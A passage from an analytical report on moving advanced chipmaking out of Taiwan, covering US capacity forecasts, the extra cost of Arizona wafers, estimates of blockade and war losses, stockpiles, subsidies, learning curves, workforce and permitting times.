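Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, could attract some of these customers. TrendForce cited Korean press reports that the building was 93.6% complete by the end of September 2025, and that Google's chip team had visited to discuss capacity. Samsung's high profits from memory chips also give it money to expand its foundry business, although a lack of money has not been that business's main problem.

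South Korea doesn't have to rely on a silicon shield the way Taiwan does, because it has a defence treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil. But its HBM is much less useful without TSMC's processors and packaging. Buyers who treat South Korea as a backup for Taiwan would need to order logic chips from Samsung before a crisis.

### Forecasts of where the leading edge will be

American and Taiwanese officials give very different figures for the American share, partly because they count different things.

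| Figure for the United States | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 40% by the end of Trump's term | all leading-edge manufacturing (a goal) | Lutnick, in Evertiq |
| 50% by the end of Trump's term | the "chip market", undefined | Trump, in 聯合新聞網 |
| 16% in 2029 | all companies' capacity at 6 nm and below | ITRI, in Tung |
| 15% in 2030, 20% in 2036 | TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below | Taiwan's economy ministry, in Tung |
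| about 30%, no date | TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below | TSMC |

The 40% goal comes from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. When the United States and Taiwan settled their trade deal in January 2026, he spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States by 2028, according to 聯合新聞網. Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026) reports a different goal from a CNBC interview, which was for the United States to have 40% of leading-edge manufacturing before the administration leaves office in January 2029. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called the first goal, moving Taiwan's capacity, "impossible".

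The two versions are nearly equivalent if they refer to advanced chips. Moving 40% of the 61% share that ITRI forecasts for Taiwan in 2029 would add about 24 percentage points to the United States' share, raising it from 16% to 40%.

Trump gave his figure in July 2026, when he said that TSMC's expansion would help the United States reach 50% of the chip market, according to 聯合新聞網's *川普再提台積電在美擴產一倍 美晶片市占率提升至50%…經長回應了*. He may have meant sales by American companies, which already had just over 50% of the world total in 2024. If he meant production, his target is further from the forecasts than Lutnick's is.

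The Taiwanese figure of 20% comes from the economy ministry. Kung gave the 2030 and 2036 estimates in reply to Lutnick in January, and the ministry repeated the 2036 figure on 17 January (聯合新聞網). The estimates leave out Intel and Samsung, and the ministry made them before TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July. They imply that the share will stay below 15% for most of this decade, since the third Arizona fab is not due to produce chips until the end of it. Arizona brought in a little over 3% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, based on 何's figures.

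TSMC's figure of 30% is hard to reconcile with the ministry's 20%. If 2 nm and newer processes made up two-thirds of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2036, 30% of that would be 20% of the total, before counting the 4 nm and 3 nm fabs in Arizona. The ministry may expect the Arizona site to be unfinished in 2036, or its estimate may be too low. According to Tung, TrendForce forecasts that Taiwan will have around 56% of the world's advanced capacity in 2030. That is a little below ITRI's figure for 2029.

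None of these forecasts comes close to Lutnick's goal on his schedule. ITRI expects the United States to have 16% of world capacity in 2029. If other countries built everything they had planned, the United States would need three and a half times that capacity to reach a 40% share. For every 100 units of world capacity in the forecast, it would need 56 units instead of 16, which would raise the world total to 140. Kung said that he couldn't reach 40% by any calculation, because anyone can already count the American fabs that will be running in 2028.

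## What production elsewhere costs and when the cost is worth paying

Estimates of the extra cost of making a wafer in Arizona instead of Taiwan range from less than 10% to more than 100%. They are often based on different comparisons, and most of the people who made them had a reason to prefer a high or low number.

### Where the money goes

TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) puts equipment at well over two-thirds of the cost of a TSMC wafer and labour at less than 2%. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* attributes about 35% to equipment, 25% to materials and 10–15% each to construction and utilities, with maintenance and labour making up the rest. A good part of the difference is probably because McKinsey averages costs over the whole life of a fab. Chipmakers write off their machines over about five years, so equipment makes up most of a wafer's cost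 while a fab is new and a much smaller share afterwards.

Equipment is the largest cost, and it varies little between countries because ASML and the other toolmakers sell worldwide. Labour costs vary much more but are a small share of the total. TechInsights puts the gap between American and Taiwanese labour costs at roughly 200%. If labour is 2% of a Taiwanese wafer's cost and costs three times as much in Arizona, the wafer becomes only 4% more expensive. In *Navigating the semiconductor manufacturing costs*, BCG expects operating labour costs to stay fairly stable as processes advance, while each wafer needs more and better materials.

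Construction and energy can matter more. Based on McKinsey's breakdown of costs, a building that costs 50% more adds 5% to 7.5% to the cost of a wafer, and doubling utility prices adds 10% to 15%. Energy is a particular problem in Europe, where Intel blamed it for part of the rising cost of its Magdeburg project. Most materials trade at similar prices everywhere, but freight to a new site costs more until its suppliers move nearby.

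A government can also raise the cost of equipment with its own tariffs. Hutcheson (2025), in *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact*, calculated that the tariffs of April 2025 would raise the price of ASML's newest EUV machine in the United States from $500 million to $604 million. If every tool became 21% more expensive and equipment made up 70% of the cost of a wafer, the wafer would cost about 15% more. A country that wants fabs therefore has good reason to exempt chipmaking equipment from its tariffs.

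TSMC's plans for its first fabs in Kumamoto and Dresden allow a rough comparison of Japan and Europe, since both were to make chips at 12 to 28 nm. TSMC originally planned to spend about $8.6 billion in Kumamoto for a capacity of 55,000 wafers a month, and about €10 billion (then $11 billion) in Dresden for 40,000. Depreciation over five years at full capacity would be $2,600 per wafer in Kumamoto and $4,600 in Dresden. Some of the gap may come from a different mix of chips, the weak yen and rising equipment prices. Germany's subsidy of about half the cost cuts Dresden's figure to $2,300, but Japan subsidises Kumamoto too.

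### A full fab and a half-empty one

Demand can affect the cost of a wafer far more than location does. A $20 billion fab written off over five years depreciates by $4 billion a year. If it can make 240,000 wafers a year, depreciation adds about $16,700 to the cost of each wafer when the fab is full and $33,300 when it is half full.

Materials, energy, labour and everything else add $7,000 per wafer, bringing the total cost to $23,700 in a full fab and $40,300 in a half-empty one, or 70% more. If the same fab cost 10% more per wafer in Arizona, a full Arizona fab would have the same cost per wafer as a Taiwanese one running at 88% of capacity. An American fab kept busy by loyal customers can therefore make wafers more cheaply than an underused Asian one. This is why finding customers matters so much to Rapidus, Intel and Samsung's Texas fab.

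After five years the original equipment is fully depreciated, and the cost of a wafer falls to $7,000 plus whatever the owner spends on new machines. Hutcheson says one of the industry's oldest rules is that a new fab should never compete against a fully depreciated one. TSMC can make existing products in its older Taiwanese fabs at a cost that a newcomer can't match at first, however well it runs its own.

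### How much more an American wafer costs

The figure that shaped the American debate comes from BCG's *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020), written with the American chip industry's trade association. BCG found that the initial investment in a new fab plus ten years of running costs was about 30% higher in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37% to 50% higher than in China.

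BCG attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to government incentives. That means 12 to 21 percentage points of the 30% gap with Taiwan came from other governments' incentives, and the remaining 9 to 18 came from higher costs in America. The association was asking Congress for subsidies at the time, so it stood to benefit from a finding that the gap was large, especially if subsidies could close it.

In March 2025, TechInsights vice chair Dan Hutcheson calculated that processing a wafer costs TSMC just under 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. He used the company's detailed cost model, which chip designers use when negotiating with foundries. His calculation compared two hypothetical fabs of the same size, built at the same time with the same equipment. The same model shows a cost more than twice Taiwan's for a new Arizona fab compared with TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, where TSMC had already written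 off much of the early investment.

Both figures can be right because they apply to different cases. Moving existing production to Arizona could double the cost, because machines TSMC has already paid for would sit idle in Taiwan. When TSMC needs a new fab anyway, as it does in the AI boom, the extra cost of choosing Arizona is closer to the lower figure. The boom has therefore made diversification much cheaper than it would be in a stagnant market.

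The prices customers pay also include TSMC's profit. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company's Arizona chips would cost "more than 5% but less than 20%" more than similar ones from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). She thought a more diverse supply was worth the extra expense. AMD had not yet received any chips from Arizona, and Su was speaking in Washington, where she had a political incentive to sound willing to buy American.

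Other executives gave a higher figure in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, Mickle's February 2026 investigation for The New York Times. They said that American chips cost over 25% more because of materials, labour and permits. They were explaining why their companies had kept buying from Taiwan despite years of official warnings, so they had a reason to make the gap sound large.

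| Estimate | Extra cost in the United States | What it compares | What the estimator stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2020 | about 30% | ten-year cost of a new fab, including incentives | its partner, the industry association, wanted subsidies |
| TechInsights, March 2025 | under 10% | two identical new fabs | sells the cost model |
| Hutcheson, April 2025 | over 100% | a new fab and a partly written-off one | sells the cost model |
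| AMD, in Bloomberg, July 2025 | 5–20% | prices of similar chips | credit for buying American |
| Executives, in Mickle, February 2026 | over 25% | prices of chips | an excuse for staying in Taiwan |

For new capacity, an extra cost of 10% to 20% before subsidies seems a reasonable central estimate. It fits TechInsights' comparison, AMD's prices and the part of BCG's gap that did not come from incentives. The first fab on a new site will cost more than that because its workers are new.

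A premium of this size hardly matters to a company selling AI chips. In the earlier example of a $20,000 processor containing $1,000 of TSMC's silicon, paying 25% more for the silicon adds $250, or 1.25% of the price. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called TSMC's wafers the most expensive in the world and said he pays for them willingly, according to the Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly. Price alone therefore can't explain why Nvidia was slow to order from Arizona. Mickle reports that Nvidia also held back because Arizona's chips were a generation behind Taiwan's. Companies that sell cheap phones or car parts have much less room to absorb the premium.

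### What TSMC tells its investors

TSMC does not publish the cost of an Arizona wafer, but it tells investors how much its overseas fabs lower its gross margin. In October 2025 it reduced its estimate for 2025 from 2–3 percentage points to 1–2, because the company as a whole had grown (TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025)). Since the same loss is a smaller share of a larger company's revenue, the lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that production in Arizona had become cheaper.

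According to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026), TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. That would bring it to roughly $175 billion, so the loss of almost 2 percentage points that TSMC forecasts for the year would be about $3.5 billion. At the same revenue, the 3 to 4 points it expects later would be $5 billion to $7 billion a year.

The guidance also allows a rough estimate of the cost gap. The company's overall loss of margin equals the overseas fabs' share of revenue multiplied by the difference between Taiwanese and overseas margins. If overseas fabs bring in 5% of revenue and lower the company's margin by 2 points, their own margin must be 40 points below Taiwan's. TSMC's overall margin in the first nine months of 2026 was 66.8%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Adding back the 2 points gives a margin of about 69% in Taiwan,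 and therefore about 29% abroad. For every $100 of sales, production would cost about $31 in Taiwan and $71 abroad.

That is more than double, similar to the gap in Hutcheson's comparison with a partly written-off fab. New fabs have high depreciation and sell few wafers at first. If the overseas share rose to 20% and the loss of margin to 3.5 points, the figures would be about $30 and $47, still a gap of nearly 60%. This suggests that TechInsights' 10% is too low for the fabs TSMC is building, at least while it keeps opening new ones. If TSMC charges more for American wafers, the true cost gap is even larger.

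TSMC has to be careful about what it tells investors, so its guidance is more reliable than an executive's remark. But it also negotiates with governments and customers, and gains when they believe production abroad is expensive. TSMC has so far managed the extra cost of its overseas fabs easily. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, 6.9 points higher than a year earlier.

### How much a blockade or war might cost

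Whether the premium is worth paying depends on what it protects against. In the most detailed recent estimates, published in February, Bloomberg Economics (2026) put the cost to the world of a war over Taiwan between the United States and China at $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. It estimated that a year-long blockade would cost about $5.9 trillion, or 5.3%.

| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
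|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| South Korea | 23% | – |
| Japan | 14.7% | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| European Union | 10.9% | – |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

Bloomberg Economics estimated that without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for older ones. It then assumed that industries that use chips would cut their output roughly in line with the shortage. In the blockade, production of phones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and production of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips and shipping is disrupted, so the cuts outside China are 75% and 65%, respectively.

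Both scenarios also include a trade shock and a financial shock. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops, American allies and China impose 50% tariffs on each other, and market uncertainty rises about as much as it did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the blockade scenario, tariffs are 50% between the United States and China and 25% between China and American allies, and the financial shock is milder.

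These assumptions could overstate or understate the loss. In a shortage, companies would put the chips they had into their most valuable products, so the loss might be proportionally smaller than the shortage. But a car missing one irreplaceable chip can't leave the factory. Bloomberg Economics estimates a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP if all production that depends on chips stopped. It also chose a full year partly to make the scenarios comparable, but expects a real blockade to end much sooner.

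Bloomberg's first estimates, in January 2024, put the cost of a war at $10 trillion and a blockade at $5 trillion, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). Those estimates have hardly changed, but the stock market's exposure has grown much more. TSMC's 20 largest customers were worth about $7.4 trillion in the 2024 version, reprinted in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. By February 2026, the ten largest alone were worth $14 trillion. Bloomberg Economics says its model may understate a crash in AI shares.

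Other estimates vary widely. Mickle obtained a confidential 2022 McKinsey report that the American chip industry's association commissioned with the encouragement of Biden administration officials. It forecast that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16%. The American figure is more than three times what Bloomberg Economics expects from a blockade. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* cites a conservative estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a year-long blockade would cost the industries that use Taiwanese chips about $1.6 trillion. That estimate leaves out most of the damage elsewhere.

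### The premium as insurance

Extra fabs are worth their cost as insurance if

yearly risk × share of the loss they avert × total loss > yearly extra cost

Suppose that production outside Taiwan costs an extra $10 billion a year and that the risk of a blockade is 5% a year. To justify the extra cost, the fabs would need to avert $200 billion of loss if a blockade happened, since 5% of $200 billion is $10 billion. At a risk of 1% a year, they would need to avert $1 trillion.

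| Loss the fabs protect against | Share they must avert at 5% risk | Share they must avert at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| War, whole world ($10.6 trillion) | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Blockade, whole world ($5.9 trillion) | 3.4% | 17% |
| Blockade, chip-using industries ($1.6 trillion) | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Blockade, United States only (about $1 trillion) | 20% | 100% |

Nobody knows the real risk. Bloomberg Economics rates the likelihood of war as "low" and of a blockade as "very low", according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. A risk of 5% a year amounts to 23% over five years, which seems high for an event rated "very low", while 1% a year amounts to 5%.

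The share of the loss that new fabs could avert is easier to estimate. Suppose spending $10 billion a year moved 5% of the world's advanced capacity out of Taiwan. A blockade would then remove 57% of capacity instead of 62%, making the shortage 8% smaller. If the whole $5.9 trillion loss shrank in proportion, the fabs would avert about $470 billion of it, and they would be worth the money if the chance of a blockade were above about 2% a year.

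But new fabs that replaced a given share of the lost chips would avert a smaller share of the total loss, because they wouldn't reopen trade with China or calm financial markets. In South Korea's 23% loss from a war, chips account for 15.5 points, trade for 6 and finance for 1.5. Even the chip figure overstates what fabs could save, because Bloomberg Economics counted only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock for each industry. If a carmaker would lose 65% of its output for lack of chips and 40% for lack of export markets, it would still lose 40% with all its chips supplied, so the fabs would save only 25 points. If these limits halved the benefit of the new fabs, the break-even risk would be about 4% a year.

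The insurance also costs more because governments start paying years before a fab produces anything. If they paid $10 billion a year for fifteen years but had protection only in the last ten, and the risk of a disruption was 5% a year, the fabs would have to avert $300 billion in losses per disruption to justify the spending. Wafers made in Arizona also give buyers of AI chips little protection until packaging plants open outside Taiwan.

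The fabs might change the risk of a blockade, and a very small change would outweigh everything else. If moving production abroad raised the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss would rise by about $12 billion a year, more than the whole premium. If it lowered the risk by the same amount, the reduction in expected loss would cover the premium even if the fabs never replaced a Taiwanese chip. We can't tell from the arguments about the silicon shield whether a rise or a fall is more likely.

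Paying around $10 billion a year looks reasonable for the world as a whole if the risk is a few per cent a year, and doubtful if it is well below 1%. The case is weaker for the United States alone because other countries would receive much of the benefit, which is an argument for allies to share the cost.

Private companies have even less reason to pay. If a blockade hurts all of them at once, a company that stayed in Taiwan won't fall further behind its competitors, while one that moved will have paid more every year before the blockade. Bill Wiseman, who co-leads McKinsey's semiconductor practice, described executives' reasoning to Mickle as "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed." In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and national intelligence briefed the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm on China's plans. Apple's Tim Cook later told officials that he slept "with one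 eye open", but the companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips at the time of the briefing.

### Stockpiles as cheaper cover

Companies could also store chips. According to Bloomberg Economics, the world's inventories would run out within weeks of a blockade, but the 2022 McKinsey report projected that many of the largest American technology companies would keep operating for several months. Both may be right, because large companies can afford bigger stocks than most.

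Storage works best for older chips. About 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from processes older than 7 nm, or roughly $39 billion a year. If interest, storage and loss of value came to 10% a year, holding a year's supply would cost about $4 billion a year, and three months' supply about $1 billion. Holding finished chips would cost more, because these figures cover only TSMC's part of the work. Even so, a stockpile could protect carmakers and appliance makers within a year or two, for less than the cost of a new fab.

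Now is also a good time to build a stockpile of ordinary older chips. TSMC told analysts in July that demand for them was "not that strong", apart from areas such as power management and image sensors, so companies could order extra chips without taking them from other buyers.

Advanced chips are harder to store. TSMC's sales at 7 nm and below were running at almost $150 billion a year. If these chips lost 30% of their value each year as better ones came out, holding a year's supply would cost about $45 billion a year. There are also no spare AI chips to store, and TSMC doesn't want its customers to stockpile them. Wei said the company checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips "will not be put in inventory".

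AI companies have some protection from a blockade even without stockpiling chips, because the processors already in data centres would keep working. They could continue to offer their existing services but would struggle to expand. A car factory has to stop as soon as it runs out of chips, so a short interruption would do less damage to AI companies than to carmakers. A long one, though, would stop the growth that AI investors are paying for.

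Governments could also pay a foundry to keep some capacity spare. Leaving half of the $20 billion fab unused would cost $2 billion a year in depreciation and would let the foundry make another 120,000 wafers a year in a crisis. But this would help only customers who had already adapted their designs to that fab, and the foundry would have to keep enough engineers to run the extra capacity. A stockpile can cover the first few months while a foundry brings its spare capacity into use. New fabs become worth their cost mainly in a long interruption.

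### Whether chip subsidies pay

Economists have not yet shown whether chip subsidies return more than they cost. The best-known recent study is *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), by Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász and colleagues. They used historical records and automated text analysis to measure government support, then estimated a model of how foundries' costs fall with experience.

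One study found that subsidies had been vital to the industry's growth almost everywhere. China spent heavily, but was not an outlier for the size of its market. A common argument for subsidies is that a country gains lasting know-how by producing more. In the study's preliminary estimates, foundries learned from production, but less than commonly believed, and much of the benefit spread abroad through shared customers and technology transfers.

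This weakens the case for a country subsidising fabs to get ahead of its allies, since the allies will learn from them too, and strengthens the case for allies to share the cost. But the economists left the effects of a subsidy race to later work, so their results don't show whether the CHIPS Act or Japan's programme was worth the money. They also did not try to measure the security benefits that governments now give as their main reason for subsidies.

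Chip subsidies look like a poor way to create jobs. Gary Hufbauer and Megan Hogan of the Peterson Institute for International Economics estimated in 2025 that each job from the CHIPS Act would cost taxpayers about $185,000 a year, roughly twice the average salary in the industry. Fabs are highly automated, so they spend little on labour. This makes Arizona affordable, but it also means that fabs employ few people for the money.

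The American tax credit may also be larger than some companies need. If buildings and equipment make up 70% of the cost of an Arizona wafer, a 35% credit lowers the total by about 25%. That more than covers the 10% to 20% premium for new capacity. It would not cover the much larger gap implied by TSMC's guidance, which may already include the credit. Companies that would have built in the United States anyway get the same rate, so part of the money buys no additional protection.

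Grants can be more selective. Mickle reports that the Biden administration cut its grants to Intel and Samsung by a combined $2.3 billion after the companies failed to find enough customers, which saved taxpayers from paying for fabs with too few orders. The SEMI trade association expects the United States to have only about 10% of the world's chip production in 2030, much the same as in 2020, despite $200 billion of spending on plants. American capacity would grow by half, but its share would barely change because other countries are building too. In a blockade, the number of chips the United States could supply would matter more than its share of the peacetime total.

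## Engineers, production know-how and time

Subsidies can pay for a fab's building and machines, but the owner also needs engineers who can make working chips with them. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and many steps affect one another. If a film comes out slightly too thick, the next machine may not etch all of it away, and nobody may notice until the finished dies fail their tests weeks later.

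Process engineers choose the temperature, pressure, gas flow and timing for each machine. Yield engineers look for patterns in the dies that fail. A ring of bad dies near the edge of the wafer may come from uneven etching, and a fault on only some wafers may come from one of several identical machines. The yield engineers then change one setting for half the wafers in a batch and compare them with the rest.

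Some causes lie outside the fab. In 2025, an outage at the Linde plant that supplies gas to TSMC's Arizona fab sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). The fab's profit almost disappeared that quarter. In Taiwan, TSMC runs its own gas systems.

The simplest formula for yield assumes that defects land at random on the wafer. If A is the area of a die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area, the share of dies that work is

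Y = exp(−A × D)

Large dies suffer far more from a given defect rate than small ones do.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone processor | Yield of an 8 cm² AI processor die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |

A wafer costs the same to make however many of its dies work. If defects rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cm², each good phone processor costs about 22% more, but each good AI die costs about five times as much. Designers reduce this loss by adding spare blocks of circuitry, so they can still sell a die with one faulty block. Even so, a new foundry can make a profit on small chips long before it can on AI processors, which is a good reason for Rapidus to start with simpler products.

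### Learning from production

Engineers find many defects only by making wafers, so costs fall as a company produces more. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured this for seven generations of DRAM made between 1974 and 1992, inferring costs from prices and sales. It found that the cost of a chip fell by about 20% each time a company's experience doubled.

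In their model, a company's experience is its own past output plus a fraction of every other company's. That fraction was about a third, so companies learned about three times as much from a chip they made themselves as from one made by a competitor. They learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, and Japanese companies learned no faster than others.

These figures allow a rough estimate of a late entrant's cost disadvantage. Unit cost is proportional to E^(−0.32), where E is experience, because doubling E multiplies unit cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.8. If one company has made all the chips so far, a newcomer starts with a third of its experience and has costs 3^0.32 = 1.42 times as high. This is a serious disadvantage, but a subsidy could cover it for a few years.

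More recent estimates for foundries are less encouraging. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) revised their earlier study, using 17,089 survey responses about wafer orders from 2004 to 2019. They estimate that costs fall by 22% each time cumulative output doubles, as much as people in the industry had long believed, but that a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount made abroad. On these estimates, a newcomer facing a single incumbent would start with costs about twice as high as the incumbent's.

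A newcomer to older processes can learn a great deal from the combined experience of the many foundries that have already made large numbers of wafers, but at 2 nm it has only a few companies to learn from. The economists infer this shared learning mainly from latecomers' prices, which start lower than the pioneers' did, though they acknowledge that temporary subsidies could also explain some of the low prices. Their data end in 2019, when EUV production had barely begun.

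The two studies disagree about whether experience carries over to the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found that it carried over usefully in only two of seven generations of memory chips, and seven new companies successfully entered the market for one of the other five. Goldberg and colleagues found that foundries do carry experience from one process to another. Their result fits the logic business better and helps explain why TSMC has stayed ahead for so long.

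Newcomers also can't count on others to share what they know. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, whether through investment, joint research or licences. Even a licence may bring little production experience, as Rapidus found when it licensed IBM's technology.

### Copying a process abroad

A company that opens a second fab for the same process can carry over most of its experience if its engineers share what they learn. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who shared what they learned in the early 1980s, when the company made the same memory chip in Vermont and in Sindelfingen, Germany. The two plants regularly compared causes of failure, and when one found a fix, the other quickly adopted it.

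*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that part of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only where they developed it. It also treats learning as the result of deliberate work on yield, not an automatic result of growing output. A fab with too few yield engineers may therefore improve slowly even when it runs at full capacity.

TSMC's first attempt at an American fab went badly. In 1996 it set up WaferTech in Washington State with three of its customers. According to Patel and colleagues, the fab took four years to run normally, and its profit margins on identical products stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, later called the American effort to bring back chipmaking "a very expensive exercise in futility".

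Arizona's yields have been much better than he feared. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's Arizona business said early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The comparison favoured Arizona because, as Patel and colleagues point out, TSMC had already run the process in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, and most of Arizona's early dies measured around 1 cm², while Tainan was making Nvidia dies of almost 8 cm².

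TSMC's Arizona fab has also made large Nvidia dies since October 2025. In July 2026 Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, told Reuters that the fab's yield was no worse than that of TSMC's flagship fab in Taiwan, according to Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but the fab would be unlikely to keep its large customers if its yields were poor.

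### Finding the people

The American chip industry's trade association estimated in 2023 that 67,000 of the 115,000 jobs the industry would add by 2030 could go unfilled. It was asking for more visas and more money for training at the time, and it assumed that the number of graduates would not rise with demand. The shortage of people who have already started up an advanced fab is harder to fix, because most of them work in Taiwan.

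TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, 87% of them in Taiwan. The White House expects the Arizona expansion to create 10,000 direct jobs, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). That equals about 12% of TSMC's current workforce, and the company also has to staff the fabs it is building in Taiwan.

In the early years TSMC offered double pay to engineers who would move to Arizona, according to reports quoted in Noahpinion's *Why not put TSMC and Samsung fabs in Canada?*. In 2024 about half of its 2,200 employees there came from Taiwan. TSMC can afford such pay because labour is a small part of a wafer's cost, but each engineer it moves to Arizona means one fewer elsewhere.

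Visas have also caused conflict. In 2023 TSMC wanted to bring in about 500 experienced workers to help install equipment, and a local pipefitters' union petitioned members of Congress to refuse the visas. TSMC reached an agreement with the state's building unions that December. In *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, Hsu and Reynolds (2024) proposed a fast-track visa programme, arguing that it would not threaten American workers because these jobs had never existed in the United States. This argument is more convincing for process engineers than for pipefitters, who already work in the United States.

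Taiwanese technology companies also recruit in the United States for jobs in Taiwan. In September 2026, 14 of them, including TSMC, offered more than 1,000 such jobs at an event in Silicon Valley, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, others hold recruitment campaign in Silicon Valley* (2026). If TSMC and Samsung built in Canada instead, as Noahpinion suggests, permits and immigration would be easier, but they would still need the same experienced engineers from Taiwan and South Korea.

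Local training is the long-term way to staff new fabs. TSMC supports 57 chip programmes at 17 Taiwanese universities and gives them design kits to teach with. *Education partnerships at the core of TSMC Arizona's talent strategy* (Choong, 2026) describes the partnerships the company has also set up in Arizona. A college can train a technician in a year or two, but a yield engineer needs years of work in a running fab. Countries without a fab, such as Australia, can therefore train only part of the workforce in advance.

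### Permits and building times

Exyte, a German company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, compared how long they take to build in different places. The table shows its figures, as reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

| Place | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
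| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |

American projects take 19 months longer than Taiwanese ones, and 11 of those months come from slower building. The other 8 come before construction starts, and permits, which people often blame for the delay, account for only part of them because some of that time goes on design. Taiwanese crews build faster because they work around the clock and have had more practice. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones show, because the builders already know it (Semiconductor Digest).

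*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for CSET, found smaller differences over a longer period. It covered about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 690 in Europe and the Middle East, and 736 in the Americas. But the American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's was 642. The number of new American fabs fell from 55 to 22 between the same two decades, so builders had fewer chances to practise.

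Patel and colleagues report that American permitting takes about twice as long as Taiwan's, where the law sets a time limit for some decisions. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* identifies permits under the Clean Air Act as the main obstacle. In October 2024 President Biden signed a law exempting fabs with CHIPS Act funding from a separate federal environmental review, as MacGillivray describes in *When Green and Growth Compete*. Those fabs still need air permits and can still face local objections. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* reports that reviews and protests have held up Micron's New York memory fab, SK Hynix's Indiana plant and Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona.

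A shortage of construction workers may now limit building in Arizona more than permits do. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, which would require 7,500 to 10,000 people each working 2,000 hours a year for two years. The Arizona site has more than 12,000 construction jobs, enough for one or two such fabs at a time. When TSMC added $100 billion to its plans in July, Huang said the physical limits on how fast it could build were the supply of construction workers and infrastructure.

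A modern fab uses around five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, according to VerWey. Both supplies have to be reliable. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's fab in Austin shut down for several weeks and the company lost more than $270 million. Taiwan also has droughts and a strained grid, so water and power don't explain why it builds faster.

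### Why Kumamoto was quicker than Arizona

TSMC started building its first Kumamoto fab in April 2022, a year after starting its first one in Arizona, and opened the building in February 2024. Both fabs began volume production at the end of 2024, about 32 months after construction started in Kumamoto and about three and a half years after it started in Arizona.

The Kumamoto fab was an easier project. It makes chips at 12 to 28 nm, without EUV machines, using processes TSMC had run for many years. Crews there worked day and night, and the region already had chip factories, suppliers and experienced workers. In Arizona, TSMC had to find local contractors for its first advanced fab outside Taiwan and bring over some of its regular builders. Hsu and Reynolds blame the Arizona delay on rising costs and labour disputes, while TSMC blamed a lack of skilled workers to install the machines.

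The type of chip seems to make a big difference to how long a fab takes. TSMC's second fabs in Japan and the United States will both make 3 nm chips, and if TSMC keeps to its dates, each will have taken nearly five years from announcement to volume production. Redesigning the Kumamoto fab along the way added some time. Even so, Japan's speed with an older process is weak evidence that it could build a leading-edge fab much faster than the United States.

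### SEMATECH and shared research

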